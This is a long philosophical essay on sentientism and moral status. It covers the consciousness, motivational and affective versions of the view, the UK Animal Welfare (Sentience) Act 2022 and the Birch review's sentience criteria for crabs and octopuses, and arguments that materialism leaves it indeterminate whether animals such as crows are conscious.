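The choice between the two versions makes little difference for crabs, which probably feel pain if they feel anything. Chalmers thinks it could matter a great deal for artificial systems, because engineers know more about building perception and reasoning than about building anything like pleasure or pain. If an artificial system became conscious without affect, affective sentientists could treat it as a tool, and might recommend leaving affect out to avoid harming anyone. If the consciousness version is right, people who followed that advice could bring about a moral catastrophe.

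### The blob on the ocean floor

Smithies uses his own imaginary creature, the Blob, to argue against consciousness sentientism. It drifts on the ocean floor, unable to move itself. It has a thin stream of sensations and thoughts, and when something red floats past it may think, "That is red." It doesn't care whether red things come or go, or whether it continues to exist. Bringing it more red things wouldn't benefit it, and Smithies concludes that destroying it wouldn't harm it.

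Chalmers discusses a simpler blob whose only experience is occasional brightness. He is inclined to give it partial moral status but says he might be wrong. He considers thought an important difference, and a blob that can consciously think seems to him to have moral status, perhaps even full moral status. He and Smithies therefore disagree more sharply about the thinking Blob than about the simpler one.

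Andrew Lee considers a similar creature by comparing two worlds with one inhabitant each. One inhabitant experiences slight brightness, and the other experiences nothing. Lee finds no value of the relevant kind in either world, and Shepherd agrees. Shepherd then imagines adding other neutral experiences one at a time, such as sounds, touches and a wider range of colours. He asks why a large enough collection of these experiences should be valuable if none of them is valuable alone. Someone who thinks the collection is valuable could answer that a whole may have value that its parts lack, but would still have to explain what the added experiences contribute.

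Someone might object that it is better to be a Blob than a zombie, since many people would refuse an operation that removed all their experience and left their behaviour unchanged. Smithies thinks they would refuse because they would lose particular experiences, such as the pleasure of drinking wine or thinking about philosophy. He imagines choosing between a permanent coma and a future in which he hears one monotonous tune in his head, and he has no preference. This test is useful because it removes the pleasures, but someone who dreads the end of all experience might well choose the tune.

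If the simple blob doesn't matter morally, Chalmers would count only beings that can feel good or bad, think consciously or experience themselves as acting. That would exclude the blob and include the Vulcan, but the criterion would then be any of three properties instead of a single one.

### Roelofs and conscious motivation

Luke Roelofs proposes motivational sentientism, a version between the other two, on which a being has moral status only if it has conscious states that can motivate it. Shepherd quotes the argument, whose premises are that a being has moral status if and only if it has morally significant interests, that its interests must be able to motivate it, and that the sort of motivation involved in having interests requires phenomenal consciousness. The conclusion is that moral status depends on being able to have conscious states that motivate.

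| Being | Consciousness version | Motivational version | Affective version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mouse that feels pain and tries to avoid it | Has moral status | Has moral status | Has moral status |
| A Vulcan with conscious goals | Has moral status | Has moral status | Has none |
| A blob that experiences only brightness | Has moral status | Has none | Has none |
| A zombie | Has none | Has none | Has none |

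Roelofs thinks the Vulcan appeals to us because we see it as an agent that strives for things and can ask for and return empathy. Roelofs is unsure whether Vulcans are possible, since on some accounts motivation requires affect. We might also empathize with a zombie, but Roelofs says this would be a mistake because the zombie claims feelings it doesn't have.

Shepherd responds by imagining a zombie version of the Vulcan that never claims to feel anything and asks only that people respect its goals and plans. People can empathize with it without falsely believing that it has feelings. Anyone who thinks it still doesn't matter has to explain why motivation counts only when it is conscious, an assumption made in the third premise. Chalmers objects that the motivational version excludes too much. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has rich conscious thoughts about mathematics but no senses, feelings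 or motivation to act. He thinks killing it would be comparable to killing a human, although he admits that it might be motivated to think.

The judgments in these cases are firmest about beings that talk, plan and work as people do. They are weaker about the blob, and when the choice is between human-shaped zombies and a chicken. People can know that killing an ordinary human is wrong without a threshold, but legislators need one for shrimps and insects, which may have simple experiences or none.

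### An Act that does not define sentience

The UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* (2022) defines "animal" as any vertebrate other than *Homo sapiens*, any cephalopod mollusc (such as an octopus or squid) and any decapod crustacean, but it doesn't define sentience. Reports and recommendations made under the Act concern the welfare of animals "as sentient beings", and Defra's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) state that every animal covered by the definition therefore counts as sentient for those purposes.

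The Act sets up an Animal Sentience Committee but does not itself ban boiling crabs. The committee may report on whether the government has had "all due regard" to the harm a policy might do to animals the Act covers, and the minister must respond to Parliament within three months. The committee's recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage, and Defra stresses that ministers need not put animal welfare ahead of other considerations.

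Ministers can add invertebrates to the list if both Houses of Parliament approve. Defra says a minister may do this once they consider a type of invertebrate sentient, but the Act doesn't specify what evidence they need. Under the older, stricter Animal Welfare Act 2006, the authorities must be satisfied "on the basis of scientific evidence" that animals can experience pain or suffering before extending protection to them. Scientists can investigate whether animals meet this test without having to define sentience.

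The British drafters had a European precedent for leaving sentience undefined. The treaty that governs the European Union requires member states to consider animal welfare "since animals are sentient beings", but does not define the expression. Defra notes that a later Commission publication explained sentience as being "capable of feeling pleasure and pain". The Animal Sentience Committee's report on the *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’* compares how British welfare laws define "animal", which is the definition that matters for officials applying a list.

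Crabs were added to the list because of scientific evidence. Defra commissioned the review by Birch and colleagues in 2020 and published it on 19 November 2021. The House of Lords added decapods and cephalopods to the bill 17 days later. The reviewers had to decide what would count as evidence of sentience, so they settled much of what a legal definition might otherwise have settled.

### Eight criteria and a grading rule

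Birch and colleagues look for four features of the nervous system and its response to drugs, and four kinds of behaviour:

1. The animal has nociceptors.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect its nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or similar chemicals change how it responds to harm.
5. It weighs harm against reward, for example by putting up with a mild shock to reach good food but not to reach poor food.
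6. It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending the part of its body that is injured.
7. It learns about harmful stimuli in ways that go beyond getting used to them or becoming more sensitive.
8. It values painkillers when injured, for example by learning to go where it can get them.

The reviewers rate their confidence, from none to very high, that each animal group satisfies each criterion. They then count the criteria satisfied with high or very high confidence. They call the evidence "very strong" if there are at least seven, "strong" if there are at least five, and "substantial" if there are at least three. They describe this scheme as approximate.

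| Animal group | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
| Squid | 4 | Substantial |
| Anomuran crabs, which include hermit crabs | 3 | Substantial |
| Astacid lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Below the lowest grade |
| Caridean shrimps | 2 | Below the lowest grade |
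| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | Below the lowest grade |
| Nautiluses | 1 | Below the lowest grade |

In the foreword, the psychologist Nicola Clayton calls the evidence for sentience in caridean shrimps "substantial", which doesn't match the count. Parliament protected every group in the table, including the four below the lowest grade. *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, by Schnell, Browning and colleagues, later reviewed more than 120 studies published up to 2024 and reached the same totals for octopuses, cuttlefish, squid and nautiluses.

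Birch and colleagues chose animals that already seemed plausible candidates for sentience, which makes it less impressive that no group failed a criterion with high confidence. They say that a review of jellyfish might have led to very high confidence that jellyfish fail.

The count gives every criterion the same weight, but some are much better evidence than others. An animal without any feelings could easily have nociceptors. Clayton finds the eighth criterion convincing on its own, since an injured animal that seeks out a painkiller seems to want relief from something. The reviewers had high confidence that octopuses met it, but very low confidence for every group of decapods, because little or no good research existed. The scheme may also count related evidence twice. Clayton asks whether animals that meet one of the two criteria involving painkillers tend to meet the other. If they do,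 meeting both is less than twice as informative as meeting one.

### What the markers assume

The criteria cover nerves, responses to drugs and behaviour, and inferring feelings from these requires several assumptions. Schnell and colleagues argue that if scientists accept a marker as relevant in rats, they should accept it in octopuses too. They look at integrative brain regions because, they argue, sentience in humans and other mammals depends on such regions. They give extra weight to complex learning because research has linked it to consciousness in people, whereas people can apparently learn simple associations unconsciously. The inference therefore starts from human cases, and the reviewers have to judge which features of those cases also apply to an animal with a very different brain.

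They also assume that sentience has a function. Schnell and colleagues write that a sentient animal's brain monitors its bodily states, experiences them as pleasant or unpleasant, and uses that assessment to guide action. This is a plausible theory of what feelings are for, and without some such theory it would be hard to explain why flexible behaviour should count as evidence of feeling. But their account of what sentience implies includes this theory, so an animal that felt pain and could do nothing about it would not fit the account.

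A crab that felt nothing but functioned exactly like a crab that feels pain would meet all eight criteria. Schnell and colleagues claim only that the criteria together raise the probability of sentience enough that ignoring it would be irresponsible. Even this claim assumes that real animals that meet the criteria are more likely to have feelings, and counting how many criteria an animal meets cannot test that assumption.

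Birch and colleagues also define sentience more broadly than their markers can test. Their definition includes feelings of every kind, but the markers focus on pain because most existing research does. An animal that enjoyed its food and never suffered might score badly. So might a Vulcan octopus, which would be conscious but have no pleasant or unpleasant feelings, and so would not value a painkiller. Schnell and colleagues later defined sentience as the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant feelings. This definition is closer to affective sentientism and fits the markers better, but it excludes the neutral experiences that the consciousness version also counts.

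### Whether other people share the philosophers' concept

Appeals to sentience in public debate rely on philosophers and non-philosophers having roughly the same concept of it. In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2010), Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery tested whether they do by describing a simple robot and an ordinary person doing similar things, then asking both groups whether each one saw red or felt pain. Philosophers tended to deny that the robot did either, while non-philosophers tended to say that it saw red but did not feel pain.

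Sytsma and Machery argued that if non-philosophers had the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness, they would have treated seeing red and feeling pain alike, because both are standard examples of it. They suggested that ordinary people connect subjective experience with whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. That would make everyday thinking closer to affective sentientism than to the version based on consciousness.

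Another possible explanation of the result is that people meant only that the robot could detect the colour, as when they say that a supermarket door "sees" a customer coming. Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan challenged the original interpretation in *Function and Feeling Machines* (2013), arguing that people's answers depend on what they think a robot was built to do, not on whether the state is pleasant. The dispute affects the two versions of sentientism differently, because someone with no general concept of phenomenal consciousness can still understand the question of whether boiling hurts a crab.

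### The magic bullet and the black box

Kammerer calls sentience a "magic bullet" and a "black box" partly because he thinks it replaces a moral question with a factual one. People start by asking who has rights or dignity and end up asking who is sentient. The new question sounds easier because scientists can study it, but it causes just as much disagreement. He compares this to appeals to the will of the people in politics. The British legislation followed this pattern when Defra asked scientists for evidence of sentience and Parliament then used their answer to extend the list of animals it covered.

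Some researchers respond by taking precautions when an animal may be sentient, or by weighing its interests by the probability that it is. Others, including the biologist Marian Dawkins, suggest setting sentience aside for now and relying on less disputed considerations, such as what animals want. Kammerer grants that these proposals address our ignorance about which animals are sentient, but his main objection is that what we already know about the mind makes it unlikely that sentience has special importance.

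People often have good reason to rely on things they don't understand, and a defender can justify using sentience as a criterion on those grounds. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works, and they were justified because they could see their patients' fevers come down. Nobody can check in the same way that sentience confers moral status. The rule can only be tested against people's judgments about particular cases, which are reliable enough to condemn surgery without anaesthetic but give little help with the blob.

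The resonance constraint offers a better reply because it gives some account of what sentience is. Being kicked matters to a mouse, but not to a stone, because it feels bad to the mouse. This explains how feelings could give a being interests without first settling what feelings are made of. However, it supports only the affective version, and anyone who accepts Smithies's full argument has to give up the claim that the Vulcan, who is conscious but feels no pleasure or pain, matters morally. Chalmers prefers to say that things can be meaningful only to a conscious being, but Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, objects that many accounts of why consciousness matters beg the question.

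A defender of the sentience criterion can also claim less for it. Chalmers is attracted to the view that any experience gives a being partial moral status, while full moral status requires conscious thought. Sentience would then qualify a being for moral consideration without determining how much it matters. This view still implies that a blob that occasionally experienced brightness would matter for its own sake, while a planet of philosophical zombies, which have no experiences, would not.

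## Whether physical facts settle which beings are conscious

The scientists who graded the evidence on crabs and octopuses assumed that each animal either has feelings or lacks them, even if it is hard to find out which. Jonathan Birch, the philosopher who led that review, questioned this assumption soon afterwards. *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* (Birch, 2022) argues that, on a popular kind of materialism, there is often no fact about whether an animal is conscious. A zoologist could then know everything about a crow's brain and behaviour and still be unable to say whether the crow is conscious, because there would be nothing more to know.

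### The argument applied to a crow

People learn what "phenomenally conscious" means from examples in their own experience, such as headaches, and take the term to cover whatever these examples have in common. If materialism is true, the common feature is some physical process in the brain.

Suppose that global workspace theory, one of the leading scientific theories of consciousness, has roughly identified this process. According to the theory, a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts its content to many systems at once, including those for memory, planning and speech. A rival theory would identify a different process, but the same difficulty would follow.

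A scientist can describe the broadcasting by what it does, which is make the same information available to many systems, or by the brain activity that does it. In that activity, certain neurons in the prefrontal cortex become active, and the activity suddenly spreads across much of the cortex. Birch calls the functional property F and the neural property N. In humans they always occur together, because N is how a human brain achieves F. Something without a human brain could have F without N, just as a digital watch keeps time without the gears that a wind-up watch uses.

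Mammals evolved the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the brain, after their lineage split from that of birds more than 300 million years ago. Good evidence suggests that human experience depends closely on mechanisms in the neocortex. Crows don't have one, so they almost certainly lack N, though they might still have F. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, one of the theory's main developers, has written that he would not be surprised to find the same sort of workspace in many birds and fish. If he is right about crows, then when a crow sees a hawk, the information reaches the systems that store its memories, plan its escape and control its calls.

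The crow consciously sees the hawk if "conscious" names F, but not if it names N. Something about how people use the word would have to decide between the two, but every state anyone has identified by introspection had both properties, so nobody has had to choose. More research on crows wouldn't help, because we have already supposed that scientists know the crow has F and lacks N. According to this argument, there is therefore no fact about whether the crow is conscious.

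The same reasoning still gives definite answers for beings that have both properties or neither.

| Being | Has F (broadcasts information) | Has N (uses the cortical mechanism) | Is it conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A mouse, if all mammals share F and N | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A crow, if it has a workspace | Yes | No | No fact |
| A robot with a workspace | Yes | No | No fact |
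| A sponge | No | No | No |

Ned Block starts from the same two candidates and concludes that there is a fact about which one is consciousness, but that we cannot discover it. To show that the answer is indeterminate, and not just unknown, one has to show that nothing makes the word "consciousness" refer to one candidate rather than the other. Birch's argument for this depends on a particular kind of materialism.

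### Type-A and type-B materialism

People's beliefs usually help determine what their words refer to. Birch suggests that "platypus" refers to platypuses partly because people correctly believe them to be egg-laying mammals. If the ordinary concept of consciousness included the belief that consciousness is a certain function, F, that belief could make "conscious" refer to F. Chalmers distinguishes two types of materialist, who disagree about whether the concept includes such a belief.

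Type-A materialists think that a perfect reasoner who knew all the physical facts could work out every fact about experience. Many of them define mental states by their causes and effects, so that pain is roughly the state that injury produces and that makes an animal protect itself. On this view nobody can coherently conceive of a zombie, because anything that functioned exactly like a person in pain would be in pain. Mary, the scientist who has never seen colour, would learn nothing new about experience when she first saw red. Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, says that philosophers now widely find these answers unsatisfactory, since Mary does seem to lack some concepts of colour experience and zombies do seem conceivable. (Strong illusionism also counts as a type-A view, but it leaves no phenomenal consciousness for anyone to locate in a crow.)

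Type-B materialists accept that nobody could deduce what red looks like from physical facts alone, but they still hold that experience is physical. A reader could know a great deal about Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens without being able to deduce that they were the same man. Likewise, pain and a certain brain process could be one thing that people think about in two ways. Zombies would then be conceivable but impossible, just as Twain could not have walked into a room without Clemens. In his earlier work, Papineau compared the special way people think about an experience to quotation. A person thinks "that experience" and supplies the experience itself, or an imagined copy of it, as a writer puts a word between quotation marks.

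According to Birch, this position leaves type-B materialists with very little basis for choosing between F and N. They deny that the concept of consciousness is a functional concept. They also think that many common beliefs about consciousness are false, such as the belief that it is irreducible or that physics could never explain it. They can keep other beliefs, such as the belief that people often remember what they consciously experience, but these are probably not specific enough to favor either candidate.

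Experts can sometimes make up for what a speaker doesn't know. A patient who complains of arthritis in his thigh is wrong about the disease, which affects joints, but he still means arthritis because he relies on doctors for the meaning of the word. Textbooks on consciousness can't settle what "conscious" means in this way, because they explain the word by pointing to the reader's own experience. Type-B materialists therefore have only correlation to determine what the word refers to. On their view, it refers to whatever property is present when people would apply the word to their own states and absent when they wouldn't, but F and N both fit that description.

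### The silicon double and the whale oil

Birch took the choice between F and N from David Papineau, who asks how scientists could ever make it. In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau imagines researchers looking for a physical property that is present whenever people report pain and absent whenever they deny it. They can eliminate many candidates this way, but they can't separate the strictly physical property behind human pain from the more abstract structure that comes with it.

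Suppose researchers try to find out which beings are conscious by studying a "silicon doppelganger", a being with the same structure as a human but a different chemistry. If someone pricks it with a pin, it will say that it is in pain. Since its structure matches ours, it would say this whether or not it felt anything, so the researchers can't learn from its answer whether it is conscious.

Papineau argues that we can rely on other people's reports because we have reason to think their brains are like ours in the relevant ways. He imagines a discovery that men and women use different arrangements of neurons to carry out the same pain computation. Women could still take other women's reports at face value, but they could no longer be sure that men who said "I am in pain" were talking about the same feeling. The candidates might also differ in whether they include a creature's history. On some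 theories, what a person experiences depends partly on past interactions with the world. An exact duplicate of a person, assembled by chance in a swamp a minute ago, would have the right brain and give the same reports but would lack the history.

A question that nobody can answer may still have an answer, so none of this yet shows that there is no fact. Papineau's further reason is that the way people use a word may not settle what it applies to. He borrows an example from Block about an Arctic people with a word for whale oil, who start to use a petroleum product that looks and works just like it. The old word applies to the new product if it named anything with the right appearance and use, but not if it named a particular substance, and people's past use of the word may not have settled which. Papineau thinks "pain" is in the same position, so not even God could know whether the silicon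 double is in pain.

Most people will feel that the cases are different. Once we know what the new oil consists of and what it does, there is nothing left to ask, but we still want to know whether the double is in pain. Papineau replies that we feel this because we can't help thinking of pain as something separate from both the chemistry and the structure. If materialism is true, no such separate thing exists.

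He says the same about whether the double is conscious at all. A natural objection is that the double must either be conscious or not. Papineau answers that it definitely "feels as it does, however that is", and that the only indefinite matter is whether our word "conscious" applies to it. This reply is awkward because a being that feels some way is conscious on the usual definition. He then uses a more neutral phrase, the double's "mode of being", which he also applies to slugs and stones, and he doubts that "like something to be" sharply divides these modes of being.

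### Monkeys, infants and neighbourhoods

Peter Carruthers accepts global workspace theory and concludes that there is no fact about whether any non-human animal is phenomenally conscious. He is mainly concerned with how much detail to include in the functional property, rather than with the choice between function and neurons. In an adult human, broadcast information reaches systems for speech, reflection and thinking about one's own thoughts. Other animals have simpler forms of some of these systems and lack others, and their minds resemble ours in many respects that don't form a single scale. Carruthers (2020), in *The Negative Semantic Argument*, says that we could decide how much resemblance is enough, but that this "would be a stipulation, not a discovery".

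In a companion piece, *The Positive Semantic Argument*, he asks what would make it true that a monkey has a state like *this*, when the speaker uses "this" for a feeling of their own that they are attending to. He compares the speaker to someone moving to a new city who says of one neighbourhood, "This is the sort of neighborhood where we should live!" The person may be unable to say what sort that is, but another neighbourhood is of the same sort if someone with the same dispositions to judge would say so after seeing it.

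To run this test on the monkey, we would have to put the speaker's dispositions to judge into the monkey's mind. But a mind that could make such judgments about its own states would be very unlike the monkey's actual mind, so the test gives no result. Carruthers draws the same conclusion about human infants. He thinks the lack of a result does no harm, because someone who knew exactly how a monkey's mind works, and how far it resembles ours, would have nothing more to learn about it. Simon, reviewing *Human and Animal Minds*, where Carruthers sets out this view, notes that Carruthers also thinks it makes no moral difference.

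In *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy* (2020), Dylan Black objects that the argument would also leave no facts about human consciousness. Carruthers answers that mature humans can make the judgments the test requires, but he accepts that there is no fact about whether young children are conscious. Many people will take that as a reason to reject the test, since it implies that whether a toddler's grazed knee hurts depends on whether the toddler can reflect on its own mind.

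Another reply is that people may be wrong to think that all the details matter. Birch suggests in *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* that consciousness may be linked to a core broadcasting mechanism, which some animals might determinately share with us even if they lack speech and reflection.

### Whether usefulness can decide what a word refers to

Nicholas Shea has proposed another way to determine what "conscious" refers to. He suggests that a word refers to the property that explains why people can use it to make successful predictions. Suppose the person who is moving also predicts that in "that sort of neighborhood" someone will soon pick up any litter. These neighbourhoods have little poverty and few guns. If the litter disappears because there is little poverty, and not because there are few guns, the phrase refers to the lack of poverty. People can also use "conscious"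 to make successful predictions. Someone who consciously sees an object is more likely to remember it later, and someone who has seen colours can usually imagine them.

Birch thinks this proposal may solve Carruthers's problem, because one of several functional properties may contain just enough detail to explain the links between consciousness, memory and imagination. But he doubts that it gives us a way to choose between F and N. A psychologist can explain the link with memory by saying that broadcast information reaches the memory systems, and a neuroscientist can explain it by tracing the cells that carry the signals. Each explanation works at its own level. Successful predictions about conscious animals that had F without N would favour F, but nobody could count them as successful without assuming those animals were conscious.

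Kammerer combines these arguments. He points out that other creatures' brain processes resemble ours in some ways and differ in others at every level, from the overall function down to the cells, and that which properties seem important may depend on the situation. Calling the crow conscious would then be partly a decision about words, and if moral status depended on consciousness, so would be the crow's moral status. Papineau describes the problem as vagueness, while Carruthers says it is neither vagueness nor ambiguity. Kammerer avoids the term "vagueness" because there is a separate dispute about whether the concept of consciousness is vague.

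### Borderline cases and degrees of consciousness

Even if "conscious" definitely referred to N, there could still be borderline cases. The neocortex evolved in small steps, so some ancestors of mammals probably had brains that were neither clearly layered nor clearly unlayered. Like the man whose hair is thinning, these animals would not clearly have or lack the property.

Michael Tye, Brian Cutter and Eric Schwitzgebel all connect materialism with borderline cases of consciousness. Cutter uses these cases to argue against reductive materialism, Tye thinks they lend some support to a view with elements of panpsychism, and Schwitzgebel accepts them. In "Borderline Consciousness", he argues that unless consciousness is everywhere or almost nowhere, it must either appear suddenly at some point in the range of animals or have in-between cases. Since nervous systems differ by small steps, he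 finds in-between cases more plausible than a sudden jump. On this view, the right answer to whether a garden snail is conscious could be neither yes nor no.

Birch calls this kind of indeterminacy mild because he expects it to affect few living species. Every living mammal clearly has a neocortex, whatever was true of its distant ancestors. Indeterminacy between F and N would be far more radical because it would cover all the birds, fish, octopuses and crabs that have a workspace, including those nowhere near the borderline of either property.

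Consciousness could also come in degrees without having any borderline cases. A person either is or isn't in debt, but some debtors owe much more than others. Or consciousness could have borderline cases without coming in degrees. There were probably borderline mammals among the ancestors of mice and cows, but a cow is no more of a mammal than a mouse is. The philosopher Andrew Lee defends the idea of degrees of consciousness against critics who think it is confused, and argues that whether consciousness has degrees depends on which theory of it is correct.

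Carruthers is among those who deny that consciousness comes in degrees. He says that when a patient is half awake as an anaesthetic takes effect, and hears only a murmur of voices, it is still definitely like something to hear the murmur. The example supports the claim that even a faint experience is an experience. It doesn't show that one creature can't be more conscious than another, just as debts can differ in size even though someone who owes a penny is definitely in debt.

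### The argument that consciousness has no borderline cases

People who try to imagine a borderline experience usually picture a half-awake patient or nothing at all. The patient's experience is dim, but it is still an experience. Consciousness therefore seems always to be either present or absent, a conviction Michael Antony calls the "intuition of sharpness".

Antony argues that if this part of our concept is correct, consciousness cannot be any complex physical or functional property, because all such properties have borderline cases. Dung writes in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* that Antony thinks the same problem affects dualists who tie consciousness to a complex physical process. In *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006), Antony identifies several problems in Papineau's argument and concludes that it does not show that phenomenal concepts are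 vague or indeterminate.

Jonathan Simon, Carruthers's reviewer, argues that there are no borderline cases of consciousness. If someone asks why a man is borderline bald, we can describe how many hairs he has and where they are, and any competent speaker will see why neither "bald" nor "not bald" clearly applies. Simon thinks every borderline case of any word must allow a description like this. He argues that no physical description could do this for "conscious", because zombies are conceivable. However much we say about a creature's brain, a competent speaker can still conceive of it as fully conscious or as having no experience at all.

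Schwitzgebel replies that we should not expect to be able to imagine borderline consciousness. Imagining it from the inside would mean imagining a clear case of experience, so our inability to imagine a borderline case is no evidence that such cases are impossible. Kammerer gives materialists a more general answer. Consciousness seems non-physical to introspection, so materialists already have to say that it differs from how it seems. Its apparent sharpness could be another introspective error. A type-B materialist can therefore accept everything Simon says about the concept of consciousness and still deny that the property is as sharp as the concept suggests.

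But materialists who use this reply need to say which intuitions they still trust and why. In his earlier response to Carruthers, Birch complained that Carruthers applies a double standard. Carruthers holds that science cannot challenge the intuition that consciousness has no degrees, but he expects science to overturn the intuition that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious.

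### Views on which there is always an answer

People who reject materialism can keep both intuitions. Dualists believe in a non-physical property that fits the ordinary conception of consciousness as intrinsic, irreducible and known from the inside. On their view, "conscious" refers to that property, and the crow either has it or doesn't. Russellian monists, who hold that consciousness or something from which it arises is part of the intrinsic nature of matter, can give a similar answer. But they also have to explain how the intrinsic properties of particles could combine into the experience of a whole crow, and Birch allows that on some versions of the view the indeterminacy could return there.

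On these views, there is a fact about whether the crow is conscious, but we don't know it and would find it hard to discover. Papineau argues that physics gives us reason to believe that physical causes fully explain behaviour. If they do, a non-physical experience would have no effect on anything the crow did. Dualists can avoid borderline cases by supposing that a law of nature attaches experience to brain processes at an exact point, but they would then have to believe that a slight difference in one neuron could separate an animal with experiences from one with none.

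Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, also gives a definite answer for every system. It assigns each system a quantity, Φ (phi), that measures roughly how much the system as a whole constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. A system is conscious if its Φ is above zero and higher than that of any system it overlaps with. Φ also gives the system's degree of consciousness, so the theory combines degrees with a sharp boundary. On this theory a crow's brain has an exact Φ, although nobody can calculate it for anything that complicated.

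The theory is precise, but some of its implications are hard to accept. Kammerer notes that a physical expander graph would have a higher degree of consciousness than a human. An expander graph is a network in which each point has few connections but no large part is easy to cut off from the rest. A large enough grid of simple logic gates would also score highly, even if it did nothing interesting, and Tononi has accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Someone who finds it absurd to deny that there is a fact about crows may find this even harder to believe. Kammerer adds that if the theory is true, consciousness is unlikely to be what gives a being moral status.

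### Whether a richer concept could choose

Leonard Dung's reply is compatible with materialism. Dung points out that the argument works only if people's beliefs about consciousness play little part in fixing what the word refers to. That is true for type-B materialists, but type-A materialists can treat "conscious" like other words for complicated things. Few people think it radically indeterminate which things are alive, remember something or earn an income, and Dung sees no reason for a type-A materialist to think so about consciousness.

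He gives examples of beliefs that might determine what "conscious" refers to: that a being that reports an object is usually conscious of that object, that a system that produces all its responses by looking them up in a giant table is not conscious, and that a brain as complex and interconnected as a human one is normally enough for consciousness. If most such beliefs concern functions, "conscious" will refer to a functional property, and the crow with a workspace will be conscious. If most concern neurons, the word may refer to a neural property.

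The beliefs don't all have to be true. They could pick out roughly the right cases, and the word would then refer to whatever natural kind underlies most of those cases, as "water" does. Since natural kinds have few borderline cases, there would usually be a fact about whether an animal belonged to the kind. Dung also thinks our concept represents consciousness as mostly determinate, which should count in favour of candidate referents that are. He grants that some borderline cases would remain.

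Dung argues that type-B materialism, the moral relevance of consciousness and the view that moral status is mostly determinate can't all be true, and that type-B materialism is the most doubtful of the three. He doesn't try to prove type-A materialism, but his argument gives someone who is confident about the other two claims a reason to prefer it to type B. The argument doesn't help determine whether those two claims are true, and it doesn't answer the Mary and zombie objections that led many materialists to adopt type B.

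In *Sentientism still under threat*, Kammerer (2024) finds it very implausible that our concept of phenomenal consciousness does not come from introspection, since the most influential definitions all appeal to it. He then argues that Dung's proposal fails even if the concept has another source, because believing that something is a single, determinate thing does not make it so. Suppose you regularly meet a man called Bob, who is in fact identical twins taking turns. You are sure that Bob is one person and that he is always either in a given place or not. Each twin is as determinate as a person can be, but "Bob" still doesn't refer to one rather than the other. Likewise, F and N could both have sharp boundaries without "conscious" referring to one rather than the other.

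Kammerer also examines the beliefs that are supposed to settle the choice between F and N. Beliefs about human brains and giant look-up tables don't help, because human brains have both F and N and the tables have neither. Other widely shared intuitions favour one candidate over the other, but they conflict. Block imagined the population of China using radios to carry out the same functions as a human brain. Many people feel sure that the nation as a whole would have no experiences, which favours N. Chalmers imagined surgeons gradually replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips that do the same work. Many people feel sure that the person would stay conscious throughout, which favours F.

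Asking which intuition is stronger might break the tie. Kammerer replies that philosophers weigh these intuitions differently, so any exact weighting would belong to particular people and not to the concept they share. This is a good objection to Dung's list of beliefs but a weaker argument that no list could work, because people can disagree about a concept they share, and some of them may be reasoning badly. For example, someone might find that the Chinese nation seems unconscious only because it is so large and slow, and that the intuition fades when the same parts are small, fast and inside a skull. That would favour F, and Kammerer describes the hope of finding a single property as faint but not entirely absent.

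Dung's appeal to natural kinds doesn't by itself settle whether "conscious" refers to F or N, because both may be natural kinds. Materialists on both sides can agree that humans have F and N and that a crow might have only F. They still disagree about whether anything in the meaning of "conscious" favours one property over the other.

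## Whether moral status can rest on a property with no sharp boundary

Suppose the meaning of "conscious" doesn't settle whether the word refers to the functional property F or the neural property N, so there is no fact about whether a crow is conscious. Someone who finds a crow with a broken wing still has to decide what to do. Critics of sentientism argue that a property that leaves so many cases open can't be what gives a being moral status.

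### The argument and its moral premise

Dung, who rejects the argument, sets it out in steps:

1. For a wide range of beings, it is indeterminate whether they are sentient.
2. If sentientism is true and sentience is indeterminate for a wide range of beings, then moral status is indeterminate for a wide range of beings too.
3. Moral status is not indeterminate for a wide range of beings.
4. Therefore, sentientism is false.

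Premise 2 holds only if nothing but sentience gives a being moral status. Someone who thinks sentience is one source among several could say that a crow's intelligence gives it a definite status anyway. Dung points out that sentience would then matter very little, because something else would decide most of the disputed cases.

Premise 3 is the claim that moral status must be determinate. Kammerer first put it strongly, writing that value and moral status "must be determinate properties", or at least that we cannot be satisfied with a view on which they are not. In his reply to Dung, he requires only that consciousness be determinate in most cases. He argues that people rely on judgments about moral status when they decide how to act. If no fact settles whether the crow has moral status, someone has to classify it arbitrarily, and any obligations that follow will be arbitrary too. Moral realists,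 who think moral facts hold whatever anyone believes about them, will find such obligations hard to accept. Kammerer grants that some anti-realists might accept them, and that a full defence of the premise would take much more than he offers.

This reasoning shows that indeterminate moral status would be awkward, which is not evidence that moral status is determinate. Birch similarly says that rejecting materialism because it leaves ethics in a bleak predicament would be "wishful thinking". The premise would be stronger if people could not make reasonable decisions about beings of indeterminate status, so it matters whether any rule would make such decisions possible.

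### Birch's rules for deciding

Birch starts from a weaker principle than sentientism, which is that interests registering in a being's conscious experience deserve higher priority than those of a being that behaves similarly but isn't conscious. A person who thinks that plants have moral status can accept this, so the problem also affects people who aren't sentientists.

The principle matters most for animals that clearly treat some things as bad. Birch describes a study in which Robyn Crook injected acetic acid into pygmy octopuses. They groomed the injured spot, but stopped when she gave them lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. They also came to avoid chambers where they had been injured and to prefer chambers they had been in after receiving lidocaine. If no fact settles whether the octopuses consciously felt the injury, none settles whether their interests deserve the higher priority.

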